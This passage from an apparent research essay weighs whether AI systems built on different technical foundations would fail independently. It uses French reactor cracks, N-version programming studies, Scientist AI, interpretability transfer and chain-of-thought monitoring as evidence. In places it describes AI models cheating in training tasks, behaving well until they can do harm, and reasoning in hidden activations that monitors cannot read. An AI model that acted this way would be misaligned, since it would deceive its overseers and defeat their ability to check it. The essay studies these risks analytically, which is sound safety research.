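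If all five companies rely on the same test and so make the same error, the chance falls back to 16%, which is again the benefit of correlation. But if they make five separate estimates, average them and abide by the result, it falls to 1.3%. Pooling separate judgements is much better than making identical ones, for the same reason that five independent chances of a warning are better than one.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should give weight to what the others think instead of acting on their own view. An essay called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle. The objection has some force, since plenty of useful acts began with one person ignoring the majority. In AI, for example, if most companies would prefer not to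 publish a warning, it is better that one of them can publish it alone.

### Cracks in the French reactors

France's nuclear power stations are a good test of these ideas because one state-owned company, EDF, runs 56 reactors of similar design. The French regulator, ASNR, explains in *Les centrales nucléaires d'EDF* (2026) that this similarity gives the operator and the inspectors solid experience, but also means a defect in the common design, manufacture or maintenance can affect the whole fleet.

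In late 2021, inspectors used ultrasound to check the Civaux 1 reactor for thermal fatigue (damage from repeated heating and cooling). They found signs of damage near two welds on the safety injection system, which pumps water and boron into the reactor if its main circuit leaks (EDF, 2022). The same check in 2011 had found nothing. EDF cut out the pipe sections, and its laboratory identified stress corrosion, in which strain and chemical surroundings together crack the steel. Engineers had thought the stainless steel in these pipes was resistant to it.

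The damage was on all four lines of the injection system. A reactor has several lines so that the others can do the job if one breaks, but here the backups had the same fault. None of the pipes burst. Later inspections of welds repaired during manufacture found three large cracks. ASN, as the regulator was then called, said these could have led to a loss of integrity under high mechanical load.

EDF then looked for the same problem in the rest of its fleet. It shut Civaux 2 and the two reactors at Chooz, which belong to the same N4 series, and found similar defects there. Inspectors also found them at Penly 1, which belongs to a different series, P'4. EDF reread old inspection records to decide which reactors to check first, and ASN counted about fifteen reactors, from every series, that EDF shut down or kept shut for longer. By 2026 EDF had checked more than 1,200 welds and found over 80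 cracks deeper than 2 mm.

For safety, where one accident is enough for disaster, the shared design worked much as the warning model predicts. A defect found at one reactor led to repairs at others before any pipe failed, and disclosure was easy because EDF owned them all. Standardisation also helped with the repairs, since EDF could develop one new ultrasound method and replace the pipes of a whole series in a single industrial programme.

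Failing together did, however, strain the electricity supply. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*, nuclear output fell by 23% in 2022, from 360.7 to 279 terawatt-hours, mainly because of stress corrosion. Maintenance delayed by the pandemic also contributed. The grid operator, RTE (2023), called it the lowest nuclear output since 1988, and Zawya's *France's 2022 electricity production falls to 30-year low* (2023) reported that France became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980. Supply was not interrupted, which RTE attributed to lower demand. In 2013, ASN had already called for spare capacity in case a generic fault stopped several reactors at once.

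Most of this loss came from the response to the warning. The warning model doesn't include losses from fixing a flaw. When all systems have the same flaw, fixing it can take them all out of service at once, and the more people depend on the service, the harder it is to stop. If a serious flaw turned up in every leading AI model, companies would face the same choice between withdrawing them all and continuing to run them with the flaw.

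Small design differences within the standardised fleet also affected how vulnerable each reactor was to the fault. EDF judged 16 of the 56 reactors vulnerable (the four N4 and twelve P'4 units) and the other 40 slightly vulnerable or not vulnerable at all. One of the main factors was the shape of the pipes, which differs between series. Nobody had chosen those shapes to protect the fleet against stress corrosion, and before 2021 nobody could have said which reactors would be affected. Similarly, a flaw in an AI model might come from transformers in general, from one way of training them or from one company's data, and companies may learn which only after they have found the flaw.

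EDF didn't have to persuade a competitor to shut down a plant, and a regulator with the power to inspect followed the work throughout. Rival AI programmes can't count on either condition, so the French case is close to the best one can expect from disclosure within a shared design.

### Assumptions that could reverse the results

All the comparisons assume that every design is equally likely to fail, but the results for five identical or five independent programmes are fairly robust to this assumption. A shared design is less likely to cause at least one failure than five separate designs with p = 0.1, unless its own p is above 0.41. Five separate designs are less likely to all fail than a shared design with p = 0.1, unless each has a p above 0.63. Mixed cases are closer. If all five programmes share a well-understood design with p = 0.1, the chance that at least one fails and the chance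 that all fail are both 0.10. If the fifth switches to an unfamiliar design with p = 0.3, the chance that at least one fails rises to 0.37 and the chance that all fail drops to 0.03. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose every system than to lose one.

The probability p may also depend on how many programmes use a design. A widely used design has more people looking for faults and paying to fix them, which should lower p, but attackers also have more reason to study it.

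Warnings may be correlated too. If all five programmes run the same test, they will probably all notice the flaw or all miss it. In that case, with a shared design, the chance that the flaw survives in all five rises from 0.017 to 0.07, and disclosure doesn't help because no programme knows anything the others don't. Before July 2026, several AI organisations had supervised their most dangerous tests less closely than their other work, so they had the same gap in their warnings. People can also fail to act on a visible sign. In 2025 EDF found marks on X-ray films of welds at its Nogent 1 reactor that were also visible on films from several earlier inspections. The marks turned out to be harmless, but ASNR notes that nobody had taken the necessary action at the time.

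Some flaws may give no harmless warning. For example, an AI system might behave well until it has the chance to do serious harm. In that case, the relevant figures are again 0.10 for a shared design and 0.41 for separate ones.

Finally, the fix has to work. In 2025 EDF found new stress-corrosion and fatigue cracks in pipes it had replaced in 2022, and Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n'est plus un problème selon l'ASNR* reported that the exact cause was still poorly understood. In the warning model, a one-in-five chance that a common fix fails everywhere would double the risk remaining under full disclosure, from 0.017 to 0.033.

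## The case for building AI on different technical foundations

If every leading AI system has the same weakness, none of them can catch the others' mistakes or take over while engineers fix the fault. Building some systems on different foundations would give them different weaknesses. One system could then check another, and there would be an alternative if the dominant approach turned out to have a flaw that nobody could fix. Engineers of dangerous machines already work this way. A nuclear plant has shutdown rods but can also flood the reactor with borated water, which still works if a rod jams. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, which engineers use more when they know less or when failure would be worse. Both conditions apply to advanced AI, because it is poorly understood and its failure could do serious harm.

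Supporters of this case want different kinds of diversity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) focuses on the small number of leading models. It argues that only rich organisations can afford to train them, so many agents will probably run on a few similar models and share their failure modes, security holes and biases. This is mostly a forecast, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little evidence so far of correlated failures in multi-agent systems in real use.

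Hannas and colleagues cite senior Chinese scientists who think it unwise to rely on language models alone to reach general AI, which is an argument for pursuing several approaches. This may bring some safety benefit, but a government that chooses approaches for this reason will favour whichever look most capable. Two other proposals are motivated by safety. One would change what developers train an AI to do, and the other would require a proof before an AI may act.

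### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would only explain and predict. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, now directs research at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 to develop the idea. He thinks the danger comes mainly from agency, meaning acting on the world to pursue goals. Today's models may pick up human drives by imitating human text, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results.

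LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main ways a Scientist AI's training would differ from the usual kind. The first is that developers would mark the difference in the training data between "someone claimed X" and "X is true". Suppose a web page claims that a vaccine contains microchips. An ordinary language model learns to continue text like this. A Scientist AI would learn the fact that somebody wrote the claim and look for the best explanation of why they did, which need not be that the claim is true.

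The second difference is that training would never reward the system for the consequences of its answers. If developers rewarded an AI forecaster whenever its election forecasts came true, it could earn more reward by swaying voters. Bengio's team calls the absence of this incentive "consequence invariance". As a further precaution, users could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist.

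The system would answer questions by weighing many theories instead of choosing one. For a question x, a possible answer y and training data D, it would approximate

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

where each h is a theory that might explain the data. If two theories are equally well supported, and one gives a planned action a 1% chance of causing serious harm while the other gives it 30%, the answer is 15.5%. A system that relied on a single theory might report 1%. Nobody can compute this sum exactly for theories about the real world, so a neural network would learn to approximate it.

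Bengio and his co-authors foresee three uses for the Scientist AI: helping human scientists, helping to build more capable AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for ordinary agents. The guardrail matters most here. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and separate software would block the installation if the risk was above a limit people had set.

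In June 2026 Bengio's team published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal argument that the predictor is safe. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The team argues that very few possible predictors do this and that training does not favour them, so it is unlikely to produce one. The proof rests on plausible assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are, but these need testing on large models. The guarantee also covers only dangers that arise inside the predictor, and someone could still build an agent around it.

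Scientist AI keeps more of the usual paradigm than its name suggests.

| Layer | Leading agents | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Network | deep neural network, usually a transformer | deep neural network |
| Data | human text, then tasks to complete | human text, with claims marked as claims |
| Training goal | predict text, then earn rewards | estimate how probable statements are |
| Taking actions | the model chooses them | separate code that people can inspect |

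According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), LawZero also planned to start from open-source models. Its approach differs in the training goal and in how the system takes actions, and evidence from the 2026 incidents suggests that these were the main sources of trouble. A predictor that is not rewarded for finishing tasks has no obvious reason to cheat at them. But it could still accept an agent's false beliefs, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5, especially if the predictor and the agent started from the same open model.

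### Proof before action

The programme for guaranteed safe AI goes further. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, set it out in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI will stay within the specification. The AI could be an ordinary transformer that proposes a plan and writes the proof itself.

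Using a proof checker to approve an AI's plans makes for a much deeper difference than a new network design does. The checker can be a short program that isn't trained on web data, and clever arguments can't make it accept a false step. But a valid proof only covers the world as the model describes it. If the model of a power grid leaves out a line that overheats, the checker will approve a plan that overloads it. A proof also needs a specification to check the plan against, and while engineers can write good ones for a chip or a train signal, nobody knows how to write one for "don't harm people".

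The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a £59 million programme on these ideas in 2024. No leading company, however, appears to have published such a proof for a general-purpose agent. LawZero's 2026 argument belongs to the same tradition but gives a weaker guarantee, because it bounds the chance that training goes wrong without proving anything about a particular finished system.

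### Twenty-seven programs for one job

All these proposals assume that systems built differently will fail differently. Software engineers made the same assumption in the late 1970s, when they began promoting N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail independently once in a thousand runs, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a million.

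The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students couldn't discuss the work with one another. Their 27 programs each had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference version.

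Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But in 1,255 of the million cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed in every one of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would most likely never have failed together.

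About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. These are mistakes that people tend to make in geometry, and nobody had copied them.

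Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". They pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because two programs can contain different mistakes, in unrelated parts of the code, and still fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for it, using 20 programs from a more careful process, and also rejected independence.

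The critics still had a point about quality. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment, using three programs instead of one reduced the failure rate by an average factor of only four. In a later flight-control experiment with stricter rules and more testing, the factor was about thirteen. He also thinks the missile task may be close to a worst case. Many of its results are true if any one of several conditions is true, so a mistake about one condition appears only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program.

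Diversity greatly improved reliability even in the original experiment. The average group of three programs failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 times for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee the reliability of any particular group.

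### Why separate work doesn't give independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this happens. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs by separate teams both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

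The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another and can't be negative.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and each causes half of all programs to fail, while the other 99% cause no failures. A typical program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, the probability of two programs both failing would be 0.005², or 0.000025. But two programs both fail on a hard input a quarter of the time, so the true probability is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 0.5% to 50%.

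The extra term disappears only if every input is equally hard. Keeping the teams apart doesn't even out the difficulty, because difficulty depends on the task and on what programmers commonly know. Uneven difficulty also makes unrelated language models look alike on benchmarks.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, then asked what changes if the teams have to use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. An input may be hard under method A and easy under method B, so each method has its own θ:

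$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance now replaces the variance. It is positive if the two methods do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. This is the formal reason for requiring the designs to differ instead of just hiring separate teams.

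In the example, each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, on which half of its programs fail. The result depends on how much the two sets overlap.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0025 | 100 times as often |
| 50% | 0.00125 | 50 times as often |
| 10% | 0.00025 | 10 times as often |
| 1% | 0.000025 | the same |
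| none | 0 | never |

The second method helps in proportion to how different it is from the first. Halving the overlap halves the joint failures, but independence is much harder to reach. It requires that inputs that are hard for the first method be no more likely than other inputs to be hard for the second.

Two systems' failures can have negative covariance, meaning that one is less likely to fail when the other does, though this rarely happens by design. Bishop describes faults in two reactor-protection programs that never made both wrong at once, because one could only err by giving 1 instead of 0 and the other only by giving 0 instead of 1. An AI guardrail could use the same principle. If agents mostly err by acting too readily, the guardrail should mostly err by blocking too much, although it would then block some harmless actions.

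Littlewood and Miller also studied how to divide methods among several systems. If only one of five systems has to work and three methods are equally good, two systems should use method A, two should use B and one should use C, rather than three using A. This supports an even mix of methods for backup systems, where disaster requires every system to fail. No such simple rule holds when two out of three systems have to be right, and mixing methods can then make things worse.

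The condition that the methods be "equally good" matters. Suppose method B fails on 60% of A's hard inputs and on 90% of another 5% of inputs that A handles perfectly. B is then very different from A, but also about ten times less reliable. An A system and a B system would both fail on 0.3% of inputs, compared with 0.25% for two A systems. Littlewood and colleagues warn that developers rarely know enough about their methods to tell in advance which case they are in.

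### How different would another AI design be?

For AI systems, θ depends on the training data, the goals that developers set and the tests they use, as well as on the network. A new architecture trained on the same web pages and rewarded for the same kinds of success may therefore keep most of the covariance. Shared goals are a particular concern. Bishop describes a European project of the 1980s in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a reactor safely. When the teams ran their programs against one another, every fault they found came from gaps and ambiguities in the shared requirements. A reward that favours finishing a task over staying within the rules is a similarly ambiguous requirement, and any architecture that learns from it could go wrong.

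Research on image recognition supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of neural networks and people, image by image. Networks with quite different layouts, all trained on the same collection of photographs, made very similar errors, even when one of them had feedback loops modelled on the brain. Their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would produce.

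Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared two language models, a transformer and an attention-free Mamba model, in *Towards Universality* (2024). They found that most of the internal features they could interpret in one model had close counterparts in the other. This similarity makes similar errors more likely, but the study didn't measure errors. Nobody appears to have compared the errors and rule-breaking of large models of both kinds after the same training.

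Until someone does, the theory and this indirect evidence suggest changing the training goal and the data before the architecture. Scientist AI does this to a fair degree. Some of the difference between agents could also come from outside the model. Tieman and Markou argue that comparisons of agents should include their instructions, memory, tools and harness. Changing these is far cheaper than training a new model, although it won't correct a falsehood the model learned in training.

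Independence will be very hard to demonstrate for the worst failures. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. Even to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, testers must see it handle about 46,000 realistic demands without a failure, and for one in a million they would need about 4.6 million. A developer who claims that an agent and its guardrail will almost never fail together is therefore relying on an argument about how they work, and outsiders should ask to see it.

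### What a second design costs

Safety researchers are scarce, and each additional design divides them further. A small proof checker needs few people, but Scientist AI is more demanding. Bengio said, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and he hopes donors, governments or AI companies will pay to train one at frontier scale. LawZero started with about $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. If only the leading companies can afford a full-sized version, they will probably build it from their own models and data, which would bring back some of the similarity Scientist AI was supposed to remove.

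Better testing offsets some of the cost of building AI on different foundations. Developers can run two different systems on the same cases and study every disagreement, without knowing the right answers beforehand. In a repeat of the European reactor project, this method found 31 of 33 faults. It can't reveal a mistake that both systems make, but even a moderately different AI would be useful for this kind of testing, whereas a strong safety guarantee needs nearly complete independence between the systems.

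Writing several versions of an ordinary program is getting cheaper. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun using language models to write many versions of the same program. But if one model writes them all, they will probably be written in similar ways, so part of the saving comes from having less diverse versions.

Another worry is that a new design may fail in ways that nobody has studied. The best answer is to use it first only to check an agent's actions, with no power to act itself. A harmful action then has to get past both the old safeguards and the new one, so the new one can't let more harm through, though it may sometimes block useful work. This holds only as long as people keep the old safeguards, and the history of N-version programming gives reason to doubt that they will. Avizienis suggested that developers could cut costs by combining versions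 that had skipped formal testing, and Knight and Leveson cite a proposal to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. An AI company with a new guardrail would have the same temptation to test its agents less.

The hardest objection is that an alternative might be stronger than today's models and harder to understand. Companies currently catch much bad behaviour by reading what their models write as they reason. A network that did the same reasoning in its internal memory would leave them much less to read. If it worked better, rivals would adopt it, creating a new monoculture that fewer people understood. This is a serious problem for a portfolio that a government chooses mainly for capability. Scientist AI is less exposed because its designers chose it to give explanations that people can inspect. But a predictor that can identify which actions will cause harm can also identify which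 actions will achieve a goal, and a short program could query it repeatedly for the next step. The people who deploy it would need controls on that use, whatever its technical foundations.

Keeping designs separate can also limit communication about safety. Airbus used separately written programs in the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. According to Littlewood and colleagues, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure from a software design fault in the diverse systems then in use, but there was too little data to say how much of this was due to diversity. Rival AI programmes would face a similar problem to Boeing's if they kept everything secret to make their designs different, because they would also lose each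 other's warnings.

In some N-version projects, teams didn't discuss their code, but when one of them found a problem in the shared specification, the coordinator sent the correction to all of them. This made the programs slightly more alike, but it removed faults that all of them would otherwise have had.

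## Whether safety methods carry over between rivals, and what sharing them reveals

The N-version teams could use one another's corrections because they all worked from the same specification. Rival AI programmes have no common specification and no coordinator, so it is harder for one company to benefit from another's safety method. The method has to work on the rival's system, and someone has to be able to teach it, which is difficult if much of it is experience that nobody has written down. Teaching it also must not reveal more than the company or its government is willing to share.

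A shared design makes a company's safety method more likely to work on a rival's system and easier to explain to the rival. But the explanation can also reveal more about the company's own system, because whatever it says about the weak points of the rival's system probably applies to its own.

### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

Behavioural tests depend least on a system's design, because testers only need to record what a model does. This is why Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory could test their rivals' models along with domestic ones. The scenarios would still run if a company switched to a completely different network.

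Behavioural tests would be less useful if the system did a different job. A test in which an agent manages a company's email makes sense for any AI that reads and writes messages, but it is little use for assessing a robot that learns by handling objects. Sandboxes, limits on permissions and filters on a model's inputs and outputs have the same advantage as behavioural tests and much the same limit.

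### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network. As a model processes text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that mean something to people, such as a pattern that indicates whether the model treats a statement as true. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and find that researchers have developed and tested these methods mostly on transformers that write one token at a time.

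An early study of whether the methods work elsewhere is fairly encouraging. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three of them to Mamba and RWKV, two designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory. One was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations as it runs. To find the right numbers, researchers collect answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, and subtract the average activations h of the second group from those of the first. They then add the difference v, times a chosen strength m:

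$$v = E[h \mid \text{behaviour}] - E[h \mid \text{no behaviour}], \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + m\,v$$

The study compared a Mamba model with a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. It had little effect on flattery or refusing requests in either model. In a second comparison, with 7-billion-parameter models, the effects of steering were often smaller on RWKV than on Meta's Llama 2, but more consistent.

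In an experiment closer to what safety researchers want, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, using only the Alice prompts. On hard questions with Bob in the prompt, the probe still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though the model gave wrong ones. It scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is about the same as its score on the transformer.

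These methods carried over because none of them uses attention. They use the running total that passes from each layer to the next:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + F(h)$$

A method can read the total whether F is an attention layer, a Mamba layer or something else. So the part of the network a method uses is a better guide to whether it will transfer than the name of the architecture. For example, a method that traces which earlier words a model attends to won't work on a network without attention.

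Later work adds some support. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that a steering method adapted to state-space models, the group that includes Mamba, improved benchmark scores by an average of 8.27% across seven such models. The benchmarks tested performance, not safety. The improvement also depended on where the method was applied, since steering other layers or components of Mamba lowered its scores.

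Changes within the transformer family can cause as much trouble for safety methods as leaving it. A common way to find out what part of a network does is to copy its activations from one run into another and see how the output changes. Barez and colleagues explain that in a model with mixture-of-experts layers, the copied activations may also change which experts the later layers choose, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of the activations themselves from the effect of the different experts. Some models have 256 or more experts per layer, which leaves a huge number of possible paths to search. Since most of the documented frontier models use such layers, rivals on both sides of the Pacific have the same problem and could use the same solution. Diffusion language models are even harder to study, because many existing studies treat the next word as the sign of what a model is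 about to do, and a diffusion model works on many words at once.

Even between two very similar transformers, only the procedure for building a tool transfers, not the finished tool. If Anthropic gave Google a probe trained on Claude, it would produce nonsense on Gemini, because each network stores knowledge in its own arrangement of numbers. Google would have to train a new one on Gemini, and for the more detailed methods this takes a lot of computation. According to Barez and colleagues, one such method can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with only 9 billion parameters. But sharing is also safer when only the procedure has to be shared. Anthropic could publish it without revealing Claude's parameters, and Google could use it without giving Anthropic access to Gemini.

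### Reading a model's written reasoning

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and about forty co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on catching misbehaviour by reading what a model writes as it reasons. They called this a new and fragile opportunity. Competitors could write the paper together because their models all reasoned in text and so offered the same opportunity.

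Part of their argument depends on how transformers work. Results move from lower layers to higher ones and never back down. A network with 60 layers can therefore do at most about 60 layers' worth of work in sequence before it has to write a token, and only that token returns to the bottom layer for the next round. A hard problem needs more steps than that, so the model has to use its text, which people can read, as working memory.

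Models don't always write down what influenced them. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. But using a hint takes little thought, so a model can do it without writing about it. Korbak and his co-authors expect written reasoning to reveal more when a task is too hard to do without it, as many of the most dangerous tasks probably are.

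A different design could remove this need. In late 2024, researchers at Meta trained a small model called Coconut to feed its internal activations back into its first layer instead of turning them into words. It did worse than a model with written reasoning on school mathematics (34% against 43%), but better on a logic test that required planning (97% against 78%). In 2025, a group led by Jonas Geiping built a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can run the same block of layers many times before writing each token.

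Passing activations rather than tokens from one step to the next is attractive because each step can carry far more information. One token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a list of 7,000 activations, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 112,000 bits. Nobody knows how much of that capacity a model could use, but a developer looking for an advantage has a reason to find out. The hybrids that Chinese and American developers now favour are less of a concern. Their memory layers also carry information from one token to the next, but they update it by a restricted rule that chips can compute in parallel, so they probably add little capacity for long hidden reasoning.

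Training can also make written reasoning less useful without any change in architecture. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write what they like to see. Rewarding only the final answer is safer, but over a long training run the text may drift into shorthand that people can't follow. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI doesn't publish the architecture of its flagships, so outsiders can't check how much of the decline came from the design and how much from training.

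Rivals could agree to keep their models' reasoning monitorable. They might promise not to deploy models that do long reasoning outside text, not to train on the contents of the reasoning, and to publish how well a standard monitor works on each new model. "Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (Korbak et al., 2025) recommends that developers measure monitorability and consider it in deployment decisions, but no Chinese company took part in the paper. An agreement would require little sacrifice as long as reasoning in text also gives the best results. If hidden reasoning worked much better, the first company to adopt it would gain an advantage over everyone who kept the promise. Agreement would therefore be easier now, before any company has a product that depends on hidden reasoning.

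### Four attempts to share nuclear safety devices

Governments have previously faced the problem of sharing safety methods with a rival. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four cases involving American devices that make it harder to set off a nuclear weapon by accident or without authorization. The best-known device is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

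The locks of the early 1960s were electromechanical switches with short codes. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, and American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at informal meetings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Officials therefore needed very little trust to share the idea, and did so within months of the Cuban missile crisis.

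By the 1990s the devices were far more complex. Some locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, and other mechanisms kept it from arming until sensors registered the forces of a real flight. Engineers had built these parts deep into the warhead so that a thief couldn't simply bypass them. Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with such devices, but the United States refused, mainly for fear of revealing how its own warheads worked. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn. American and Chinese laboratories began an exchange on arms control and the protection of nuclear material in 1994, but it collapsed after a congressional inquiry, the Cox Report of 1999, accused China of stealing American weapons secrets.

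Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might seize one. The United States paid for training and for equipment to guard Pakistan's nuclear sites but withheld the devices that go inside a warhead. American lawyers doubted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed such help. Pakistani officials feared, among other things, that American hardware might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. The two countries' weapons scientists had hardly ever worked together, so neither side had much reason to believe the other's assurances.

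The United States shared complex safety technology with Russia through an exchange that ran from 1994 to 2005. In December 1994, the two governments signed an agreement that let their weapons laboratories exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. Their scientists already knew one another from a joint experiment in 1988, when they measured each other's underground nuclear tests, and from 1992, when the directors of the main laboratories visited each other's sites. The participants agreed in advance what they could discuss, and concentrated on general techniques and procedures instead of the design of any particular weapon.

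Ding gives two reasons why complex devices are harder to share. The first is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers gain from experience and can't fully put into writing. A speech is enough to explain a combination lock, but a device with many interacting parts takes months of demonstrations and questions. The second is integration, because when a device is part of the weapon, nobody can explain how to fit it without discussing the weapon. For both reasons, regular contact between engineers is decisive. They need it to pass on the skill, and they also learn from it which subjects to avoid and whether they can trust their counterparts to avoid them too.

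Four cases can't rule out other explanations. In the 1990s Russia was weak, fairly friendly and already had thousands of warheads, so the United States had less to lose by helping it than by helping China or Pakistan. Pakistan's legal status was also different. But the United States shared the simple locks with the Soviet Union at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, which complexity can explain and friendship can't. The argument that contact between scientists mattered is weaker because it rests mostly on comparing Russia with China, and Russian and American scientists could meet partly because their governments were on good terms.

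### Which AI safety methods a rival could learn

Nobody appears to have placed AI safety methods on Ding's scale, but his two reasons suggest a rough order.

| Method | Can a company explain it in writing? | What the explanation reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios with their code | yes | which failures the company worries about |
| A rule against training on written reasoning | yes | almost nothing |
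| A procedure for reading a model's internals | mostly | little, unless it includes results from the company's own model |
| A monitor for agents | partly | what the monitor catches and misses |
| Safety training | only in outline | training data, rewards and much of how the company builds its models |

Test scenarios, like the early locks, are easy to share. Anthropic published Petri and the blackmail scenario, and anyone could run them without meeting with the company. Safety training, like a device inside a warhead, is harder to share without revealing how the system is built. Anthropic's experiments suggest that models learn reckless habits in training environments where they can cheat, so a company helping a rival avoid this would have to explain how it designs environments and rewards. Those environments also teach models to write code and operate computers, so the explanation would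 reveal how the company trains those abilities too. Much of the skill is in noticing when a training run is going wrong, which engineers learn by watching many runs.

A shared design reduces the tacit knowledge a rival needs, because its engineers already run similar training. A DeepSeek engineer would understand a description of a faulty reward in minutes, while a specialist in brain-inspired AI might need weeks to apply it. However, a shared design does not make integration easier, and the more closely the two training methods match, the more directly the rival can use whatever it learns about the rest of the system.

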